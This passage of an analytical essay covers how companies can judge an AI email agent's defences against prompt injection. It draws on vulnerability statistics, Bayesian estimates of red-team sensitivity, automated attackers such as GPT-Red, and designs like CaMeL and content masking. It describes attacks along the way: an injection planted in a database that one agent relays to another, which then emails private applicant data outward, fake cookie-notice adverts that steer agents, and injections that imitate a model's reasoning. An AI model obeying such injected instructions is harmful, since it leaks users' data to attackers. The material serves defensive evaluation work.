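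Payment cards, one of Böhme and Moore's two cases, fit the model well. British banks introduced chip cards with PINs in the mid-2000s. Fraud with copied and stolen cards fell in British shops, but criminals moved to phone and online purchases, where the chip made no difference, and to using copied magnetic stripes abroad. Total losses fell for about two years, but by 2007 they were higher than before the change. The banks could tolerate this because they could refund customers and could see from their fraud figures where criminals had gone.

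Someone who tested only copied cards in British shops would have seen a real and lasting improvement but been wrong about fraud as a whole. Criminals ignored the known way around the PIN because it cost more than using a card where shops didn't ask for one. Blocking an easier route can make it worthwhile to exploit a weakness that nobody has used for years.

Repairs to AI systems have side effects that the model's fixed price may not capture. Zhang and colleagues trained one detector on their own pop-ups, which reduced the attack's success rate from about 90% to zero. But the retrained detector raised false alarms on 38.9% of harmless pop-ups for one type of agent and 76.7% for the other, up from 1.1%. Few companies would keep a detector with so many false alarms, so attackers might be able to exploit the old weakness again.

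### What the records of attacks show

Attacks on ordinary software are far better recorded than attacks on AI models. Loupia (2026) reports in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* that VulnCheck counted more than 100,000 new vulnerabilities between January and mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025. Attackers have exploited only about 1.4% of these, or 1,363, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *100.000 CVEs*.

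VulnCheck's figures for 2025 also support the view that most weaknesses never attract an attacker. By the end of December, attackers had used about 1% of that year's flaws, or roughly 480, although VulnCheck had found exploit code for more than 10,000. Much of that code didn't work, particularly code written by AI, so fewer than 10,000 of the flaws were easy to exploit.

But a small share of a growing total can still mean more attacks. Garrity compared the first half of 2026 with the previous six months and found 45% more published flaws and 10% more newly exploited ones. The exploited share therefore fell by about a quarter, and a company that watched only that share would have thought its position was improving even though attackers were using more flaws.

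The rise since then looks steeper. VulnCheck counted 884 newly exploited flaws in 2025, so the 1,363 for 2026 is already 54% higher. Garrity had counted 495 by the end of June, about 83 a month. If both counts were made by the same rules, attackers began exploiting about 195 more flaws a month after that. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard that combines several catalogues, showed 674 for the first eight months, close to the earlier pace. Either exploitation accelerated sharply in the autumn or the catalogues use different counting rules.

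The percentage can also mislead because it divides the number of flaws that attackers first exploited this year, some of them published in earlier years, by the number published this year. Zero Day Clock declines to calculate it because more organisations can now register flaws, which raises the number published without any change in attackers' behaviour. The percentage also underestimates the share of published flaws that attackers will eventually exploit, since they often start using a flaw months or years after its publication. Trend Micro cites an estimate that around 5% of published flaws are eventually seen in attacks.

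Attackers have also become faster. Garrity found that the median time from a flaw's publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Cornelißen cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that 88% of attacks using published exploit code began within 48 hours of the code's release. Attackers ignore most flaws, but once someone else publishes working exploit code, they can use it within days.

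Google's researchers see a similar pattern, though they count far fewer exploited flaws, with 141 in the first eight months of 2026 compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, in *Google*). They attribute the rise mainly to attackers quickly turning known flaws into working attacks, and think AI may help attackers compare the old and new versions of a program to see what a fix changed. A fix can therefore show attackers how to break into any system that hasn't installed it yet.

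In November 2026 the NCSC said it had seen a marked rise since September in attacks assisted by AI. By Martin's account, the agency found that these attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but exploited no new weaknesses. The attackers were using automated tools that others had built for red teams, with cheap open models or resold access. They lowered the cost of each attempt, which can make an old method profitable again even if its success rate stays the same. Research on adaptive attacks mostly ignores this kind of adaptation. A static attack suite covers these attackers better than it covers a skilled researcher, provided someone keeps it up to date.

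A scare in October 2026 shows how hard it is to interpret a lack of reported attacks. On 21 October, the makers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Five days later, SC Media UK reported in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) that attacks had succeeded on a researcher's deliberately vulnerable servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation. Five days is short compared with a median of 80 days. Several large organisations, including the BBC, had temporarily limited access to their sites. If those limits helped, attacks were lacking partly because defenders had not relaxed.

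None of these figures measure prompt injection. VulnCheck found 28 exploited flaws in AI products in the first half of 2026, but they were in the surrounding software, such as tools for building agents. Most of the injections in *BrowseSafe++* came from real websites, so they give some idea of what people plant on the live web. They rarely worked until Chen and colleagues adapted them, so the original writers evidently hadn't made them as effective as known methods allow. But the collection can't show how common injections are or how many have worked on real users.

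### If nobody seems to attack

Suppose the company releases its email agent and hears of no successful attack for a year. Its defences may be good, attackers may not yet have a way to make money from the mail, they may have easier targets, or the company may have missed the attacks.

The last possibility is the easiest to put into numbers. If the company notices each successful attack with probability d, and attacks occur independently at a steady rate, then a year without a known attack gives a 95% upper bound on the number of successful attacks to expect per year of about

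3 / d

That is three if the company notices everything and 30 if it notices one in ten. It may notice an even smaller share of injections that forward mail silently, because the agent does its usual work and the user has no reason to complain.

Defenders' knowledge of attacks on ordinary software also depends on who is looking. VulnCheck runs real, deliberately vulnerable computers on the internet to see what attackers try. In the first half of 2026 it saw attackers exploit 61 of the 495 newly exploited flaws there, and the US government's main catalogue of exploited flaws listed only 12 of those 61. The government has its own rules for what to list, so this doesn't measure detection alone, but a company that relied on the catalogue would have missed most of the flaws attackers exploited on these machines. Garrity also found that 79 sources were each the first to report at least one exploited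 flaw. Three of the six most frequent were Patchstack, Wordfence and VulnCheck itself, and the first two specialise in WordPress, a program for running websites. A third of the exploited flaws were in programs of that type, which attackers target heavily but which many of the sensors also monitor.

The company could collect data that would help separate the four explanations:

| Why there are no known attacks | What the company would probably find |
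|---|---|
| No incentive yet | Hardly any injections arrive, even in decoy inboxes that seem to hold valuable mail |
| Poor detection | Its monitors miss many test injections that its own staff plant |
| Easier targets | Criminals get the same customers' mail in other ways, such as phishing for passwords |
| Real security | Varied injections arrive, succeed in decoy inboxes with the defences off, and fail in protected ones |

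The decoys are the most useful of these, because they give the company something to compare its real inboxes with. Suppose 1,000 injections from strangers reach undefended decoys and 40 work, while none of 1,000 similar ones work on protected decoys. Then the defences are stopping attacks that people actually use. If none work in either group, the attackers are weak and the company has learned almost nothing about its defences. If no injections arrive, the decoys may look unconvincing, or attackers may not be interested yet.

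Several explanations can be true at once, and some will stop being true sooner than others. A lack of incentive can end quickly when somebody finds a way to sell what the attack yields, as ransomware did for access to computers. Easier targets disappear when their owners repair them. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency without changing their goals much. If so, the company should pay particular attention to attacks that people already want to carry out but have so far found too much work.

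## What evidence would justify lowering concern?

Decoy inboxes show a company only the attacks that people already send. For all other attacks, it has to rely on its own tests of its email agent. A failed test attack should reassure the company in proportion to the chance that the attack would have succeeded if the agent had an exploitable flaw.

Call that chance d, and let π be the probability of a flaw that the company assumed before the test. If the red team finds nothing, Bayes's rule gives the new probability:

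P(flaw | nothing found) = π(1 − d) / [π(1 − d) + 1 − π]

Suppose the company starts with a 50% probability that its system has a flaw, and the test finds none. If the test had only a 10% chance of exposing an existing flaw, the probability falls to 0.45/0.95, or 47%, and the company has learned almost nothing. If the test had a 90% chance, the probability falls to 0.05/0.55, or 9%, even though the red team's report could be the same in both cases.

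The starting estimate matters too. Adaptive attackers have broken most of the published filters and trained defences they attacked, so a company that relies on one might reasonably start at 90%. Even the better test would then lower that estimate only to 47%.

A second test helps most if it can find what the first one missed. Suppose there is a 50% probability that a system has a flaw, and each test has a 50% chance of exposing it if it exists. If the first test finds nothing, the probability of a flaw falls to 33%. If a second test also finds nothing, the probability falls to 20%, provided the tests miss flaws independently. If both tests use the same methods and miss the same flaws, the second adds nothing and the probability stays at 33%.

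### Testing the red team

Software engineers have long planted bugs in programs to see how many a review catches. The company can test its red team the same way, using deliberately weakened versions of its agent. It could switch off the filter, leave attachments unfiltered, or swap in an older model that often obeys injections. It would then give the red team these versions mixed with the real one, without saying which is which.

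Testers should try each attack on the version with no defences first, because an attack that can't break even that version has a d close to zero. The fixed injection that never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, would have failed this check.

Suppose the team finds 18 of 20 planted flaws. The best estimate of d is 90%, but with so few flaws the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. At the lower end, a company that initially put the chance of a flaw at 50% should still put it at 24%.

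Planted flaws may also be easier to find than real ones, since someone on the defender's side had to think of them. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) tested two automated attackers on a coding agent in ten scenarios where the goal was to steal data. The attackers were GPT-Red, which OpenAI trained specifically for red-teaming, and the ordinary GPT-5.5. They made similar progress on the easier scenarios, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept going. A company that had calibrated both on easy flaws would have rated them about equally.

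Giving the team the design documents and using both people and automated tools are easy ways to raise d. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't try.

### What GPT-Red's failures show

OpenAI trained GPT-Red by self-play, in which attacker and defenders learn by competing. In each round, GPT-Red can edit one thing that a defending model will read, such as a search result or a file. It tries out versions of the edit on the defender and submits the best one. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works within the rules, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task. The training used about as much computing power as OpenAI had used for the same stage of training its recent GPT-5 models.

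OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios in a copy of a public contest, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. Access to the target explains part of the gap. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it had to submit an attack without trying it first, and clearly better when it could practise on the target.

GPT-Red's failures against a newer model are informative because it succeeds against older ones, whereas a weak attacker would have failed against both. In the same kind of exercise, its average success rate against GPT-5.6 was below 4%. That figure is an average over attempts, while the 84% against an older model is a share of scenarios, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is far too large for the difference in measurement to explain.

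However, OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, which makes GPT-Red's test results a less reliable measure of the flaws that remain. Suppose a model has 100 flaws and the attacker can find 84 of them. If training repairs those 84, the attacker finds nothing in the next test, even though 16 flaws remain. Its 84% detection rate no longer applies, because it can't find any of the remaining flaws.

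OpenAI reduced this problem by holding some attacks back. It trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also kept whole datasets and the entire area of agentic coding out of training. The model's average resistance in these tests ranged from just over 50% to 89%, although Wallace and colleagues say that labelling errors and ambiguous cases keep some scores below 100%. By contrast, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, which are attacks in the chat that try to override the developer's instructions. A buyer who saw only the 0.05% figure would greatly overestimate the model's resistance to unfamiliar attacks.

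GPT-Red also had less training on images, jailbreaks and conversations with several messages. Consistent with that, experts at the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 within hours. A company that trains its agent on one red team's attacks should have a different red team run the final test.

### Counting distinct attacks

A red team that reports thousands of successful attacks on a weakened system seems to have a high d, but many of them may be the same attack. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two automated attack tools on a small open model, Qwen3-4B. PISmith broke 69% of 560 practice tasks and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer broke 33% and collected 4,282.

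The team then trained one copy of the model on each collection and attacked both copies with three methods not used in the training. The most successful method broke 19 of 40 tasks on the copy trained on the larger collection and 11 of 40 on the other.

The larger collection led to the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons that He and colleagues ran, but apart from the 19 against 11, the gaps were only one or two tasks. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, also points out that simple attacks had already broken all 40 tasks on the unprotected model. These results are weak evidence that a bigger collection makes a defence worse, and better evidence that the number of successes is a poor measure of how much a red team has covered.

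He and colleagues think the tools got stuck because a tool that finds a working trick, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already complete, tends to use it everywhere. Rewards for variety didn't prevent this because they measured differences in wording, and RL-Hammer could earn them by changing capital letters.

To count tricks instead of wordings, the team had a language model describe how each injection redirected the agent, then reduced the thousands of descriptions to a small set of components. Another model scored from 0 to 1 how well those components explained attacks from a separate source. RL-Hammer's score on Qwen3-4B levelled off early at about 0.20, while a new tool that received extra reward for unfamiliar tricks reached about 0.60. Both scores depend on a language model's judgement and a single outside source of attacks, so the comparison is more informative than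 either score alone.

The company could do a rougher version by hand, with two teams attacking the same weakened agent. Suppose one team finds 12 tricks, the other finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. If the teams work independently and every trick is equally easy to find, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8, or 15. Together the teams have found 14, so they have probably missed about one. If only 3 tricks were on both lists, the estimate would be 40, and the teams would have found 19 and missed about 21. Both teams will tend to find the easy tricks first, which increases the overlap, so the true total is probably higher than the estimate.

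### Proofs that cover small changes

Even a good red team tries only a sample of possible attacks. Certified robustness instead offers a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter a model's answer. In randomised smoothing, the best-known method for image classifiers, the answer is the label the classifier gives most often across many noisy copies of an image.

Suppose the noise in each pixel value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the classifier gives the winning label on a share p of all possible noisy copies. Then no change shorter than the radius

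R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values.

The proof works because an attacker who changes the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. The worst classifier for the defender has a flat boundary perpendicular to the attacker's change. With that boundary, a change of length r lowers the winning label's share from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above one half as long as r is less than R. Every other classifier with the same p does at least as well, so the proof requires no knowledge of the network's internals. The defender can only estimate p from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee has a small stated chance of error.

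If σ is 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 and p is 99%, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so an attacker who spread the change evenly could alter each value by only 0.0015 within that radius, less than half a step on the usual 255-step scale. A sticker on a stop sign changes the picture by far more than the radius. More noise can extend the radius, but it also makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary images.

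A limit of this kind helps little with the email agent, because the attacker writes the whole message. A proof that covered changes of up to five words wouldn't apply to a new email. Herley observes that every formal proof of security starts from assumptions about what attackers can and cannot do. A defender who wrongly assumes that attackers cannot do something finds out when an attack first succeeds.

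### Designs that limit what a hijacked agent can do

For agents, guarantees are more useful when they limit what the agent can do after reading malicious text. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced one design for this, CaMeL, in 2025. It uses two language models. One receives the user's request but no emails or web pages, and writes a short program listing the steps to take. The other reads the untrusted content but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and can check every tool call against a security policy.

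Suppose a user wants to send an assistant a summary of today's mail. One model writes a program that fetches the mail, has a second model summarise it, and sends the result to the assistant. A malicious email can corrupt the summary, but it can't add a step that forwards mail to a stranger, because the first model wrote all the steps without seeing any email. CaMeL uses this design. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), it stopped nearly all the attacks in *AgentDojo* while completing about as many tasks.

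That guarantee covers a single agent. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL but without any of its optional policies. The user wanted a summary of job applicants sent to a colleague. The first agent got the data from a database in which the researchers had hidden an instruction, and it passed the summary to another agent as part of a request. The receiving agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

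On a wider benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when each agent had its own CaMeL. A company that looked only at the 0.2% would have thought the system almost perfectly secure, although the researchers had built an attack that got through. They blocked that attack by passing untrusted data between agents in a separate channel, and no attack on the benchmark then succeeded. The agents completed fewer tasks with this protection, but the loss was modest for the strongest models.

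The loss of performance is much greater for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The planning model can't see the screen, so its plan has to cover whatever might appear there. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) found that such plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four for *AgentDojo* tasks. On a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, the protected agents kept at most 57% of the leading models' performance.

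Foerster and colleagues also describe an attack that the guarantee doesn't cover, which they call branch steering. Many plans include a step for closing cookie notices. An attacker can buy an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice, and the agent, following its plan exactly, clicks on it and lands on the attacker's site.

Content masking, which Nikolić and colleagues developed for web agents, gives up less. The agent sees the page with labelled gaps in place of reviews, comments and other untrusted text. To learn about a hidden passage, it asks a second model, which may answer only with a number, a date, yes or no, or a choice from a fixed list. An injected instruction can't fit into these answers. On 100 tasks across ten purpose-built websites, agents with masking completed about as many tasks as agents without it, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost.

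The restriction makes an agent less useful when the user wants the text itself. An agent with masking couldn't tell the user what feature a GitLab issue requested unless the user approved the extracted wording. The email agent's summaries have the same problem, so the company would have to show them to the user without letting the model that sends mail read them.

Masking also depends on honest website owners and correct labels. When Nikolić and colleagues used a language model to label groups of untrusted elements, it missed none on Reddit, about 7% on Booking.com and 10% on GitLab. Even with perfect labels, an attacker can make the second model give a false answer of the permitted kind, which can lead the agent to pick the wrong repository, for example.

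A third design lets the agent read anything but restricts what it can send. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) presents a browser extension that checks every request from the agent's browser to a website. It checks requests because their meaning is clear, whereas a click on a given spot can have many different effects. A rule can therefore allow only orders below $50, for example. The extension made tasks take 7.25% to 15% longer. Someone must also list what each website's requests do, and the extension adds no protection for requests missing from that list.

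Meng and colleagues don't try to determine why the agent makes a request, so an injection can still misuse any action the rules allow. A rule that lets the email agent write only to colleagues would stop it from emailing strangers, but an injection could still make it send a colleague false information. Meng and colleagues say that their design blocks branch steering because it never relies on what the screen shows. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) argues for less optimism, because an agent that enters an unexpected branch may still have permissions meant for another part of the task. That objection seems right whenever a task needs broad permissions.

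Failed attacks are more informative against designs like these. The red team can assume the model has already obeyed the attacker and check whether any forbidden action gets through, rather than guess which of countless wordings might persuade the model. Meng and colleagues' list for GitLab had 51 entries, few enough to test every one.

### Claims that a test can refute

No observation can refute a claim of insecurity. As a partial answer, Herley suggests stating the conditions under which a defence should make an observable difference. If those conditions hold and people without the defence do just as well, the claim that it helps is wrong. The conditions have to be more specific than "given a sufficiently motivated attacker", Herley's example of a bad one, because anyone can say after a failed attack that the attacker wasn't motivated enough.

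Comparing outcomes works poorly for rare attacks. If an attack hits one unprotected user in a million each year, the company would have to leave about three million users unprotected for a year to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

A claim is easier to test if it specifies an attacker, a budget and a period, because the company can pay people to play that attacker. Suppose the company claims that nobody who knows the design and spends up to $5,000 will get the agent to forward private mail within six months. It could give 20 separate teams the design, $5,000 each and a reward for success. One success would refute the claim. If all 20 fail, the 95% upper bound on the chance that such a team succeeds is about 14%. This bound is much looser than the 1% from the 300 emails, but it covers a whole campaign by an attacker who can adapt, which is what the claim is about. It also assumes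 that the teams are about as good as the real attackers.

*Guarantees in Security* (2024) recommends revising security claims after each counterexample, as scientists revise theories. But if a team gets in through a calendar invitation, the company could exclude calendar invitations from its claim instead of fixing the problem. After enough such revisions, the claim would be true but useless to customers.

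### Safety cases for misuse

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for an imaginary AI assistant that could help someone cause large-scale harm. The attacker is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks on the attempt. The developer claims that the assistant, with its safeguards, doesn't raise the expected harm above a set threshold.

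Red-teamers try to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many answers each person gets over time. The developer leaves their accounts open so that the search isn't interrupted, then adds the time they would have lost to bans. A separate team measures that time by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks. The developer then estimates how many novices would be willing to spend that long.

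A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the effort needed to bypass safeguards can affect a developer's decision. Suppose 100 novices a year would make a serious attempt, each with a 0.1% chance of success alone and a 1% chance with the assistant's full help. The expected number of successes is 0.1 a year without the assistant and 1 with an unprotected assistant. If getting past the safeguards takes 200 hours and only ten novices would spend that long, the expected number is 10 × 1% + 90 × 0.1%, or 0.19. The protected assistant therefore adds 0.09 a year, just below a threshold for action of 0.1. If a new jailbreak cuts the work to 20 hours and 60 novices would do it, the assistant adds 0.54 a year, and the developer has to act.

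Clymer and colleagues allow one month, as a placeholder, for the developer to notice a growing risk and correct it. The developer therefore has to show that the risk will stay below the threshold for the coming month even if the safeguards suddenly stop working. Under their plan, red-teaming continues after release, and the developer watches black markets and social media for new attack methods.

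Outsiders can check some parts of this argument, such as how long skilled people need to get past the safeguards. Other parts depend on expert judgement, particularly how many novices would try and how long they would keep trying. The argument also assumes that the assistant adds risk only by helping novices, which would be hard to defend for a model that could help trained scientists.

The safety case, which some staff of the UK AI Security Institute helped write, follows the institute's five-step guidance, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*. As Clymer and colleagues apply it, the developer states which attackers and harms the safeguards must handle, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence about them in two steps, and turns the evidence into an argument. The research organisation GovAI writes in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards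 Against Biological Misuse* that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work. It recommends that companies report results on shared benchmarks, along with how often their safeguards block harmless requests.

### Comparing the loss avoided with the cost

The company can now decide whether another defence is worth buying. Let q be the probability of an exploitable flaw after testing, a the chance that somebody exploits such a flaw within a year, s the share of those attacks that the new defence would stop, and L the loss from a successful attack. The defence is worth its yearly cost C if

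q × a × s × L > C

C should include legitimate mail that the defence blocks and time that users lose. Estimates of what an attack costs help the company choose a.

Suppose a is 30%, L is $500,000, and a second filter costs $20,000 a year and would stop half the attacks. After the poor test, q is 47% and the filter prevents an expected loss of about $35,000 a year, so the company should buy it. After the good test, q is 9% and the filter prevents only about $7,000, so the company can spend the money elsewhere. If L were $5 million, the filter would be worth buying even after the good test.

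The rule does not work for catastrophic losses. If a successful attack would cost $10 billion, a one in 100,000 annual chance means an expected loss of $100,000 a year, and a one in a million chance means $10,000. No red team can tell those two probabilities apart. The developer needs to either use a design that rules out the harmful action or keep the dangerous capability out of the product.

Deciding not to buy a second filter is very different from removing the first, because the red team attacked the agent with the first filter on. Its failure is evidence about the agent and the filter together. Suppose the chance of a successful attack is 3% a year with that filter and 30% without it. Removing it would save $20,000 a year but add $135,000 in expected losses. Herley similarly points out that ship passengers with and without lifeboats fare equally well until a ship sinks.

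Before removing a defence, the company should repeat the test with that defence off. Lowering the priority of a threat requires less evidence, because the company can easily reverse that decision. For example, it might test every six months instead of every month and move two engineers to other work, while keeping the filter and the monitoring in place.

### Events that should reopen the question

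Each number in the rule can change even if no attack on the company succeeds. For example, the UK AI Security Institute counts new agent frameworks and newly discovered ways around safeguards among the outside developments that can affect what a model can do. The company should decide in advance which events will lead it to test again.

| Event | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A new attack method | Old tests may not have covered it, so q rises | Injections that imitate the model's own reasoning, which an early version of GPT-Red found and which worked on GPT-5.1 up to 95% of the time or more |
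| A more capable model | The agent can finish attacks that it used to bungle, so q rises | The web agents that began WASP attacks but got lost |
| Wider permissions | A successful attack does more damage, so L rises | The email agent gains the power to pay invoices |
| Cheaper tools | More people find the attack worthwhile, so a rises | Somebody publishes a program that writes and tests injections |
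| A link to another agent | A guarantee may no longer hold, so q rises | The agent starts passing email summaries to a colleague's agent |

A new attack method can undo most of the reassurance from a good test. Suppose the company reached a probability of 9% because its red team would have found 90% of the flaws that attackers could then exploit. If a new method makes more flaws exploitable, and the old test would have found only 20% of those that attackers can exploit now, the same test result lowers the probability only to 44%. To bring that figure back down, the company can add the new method to the red team's tools, use planted flaws to check that the team can apply it, and attack the current agent again.
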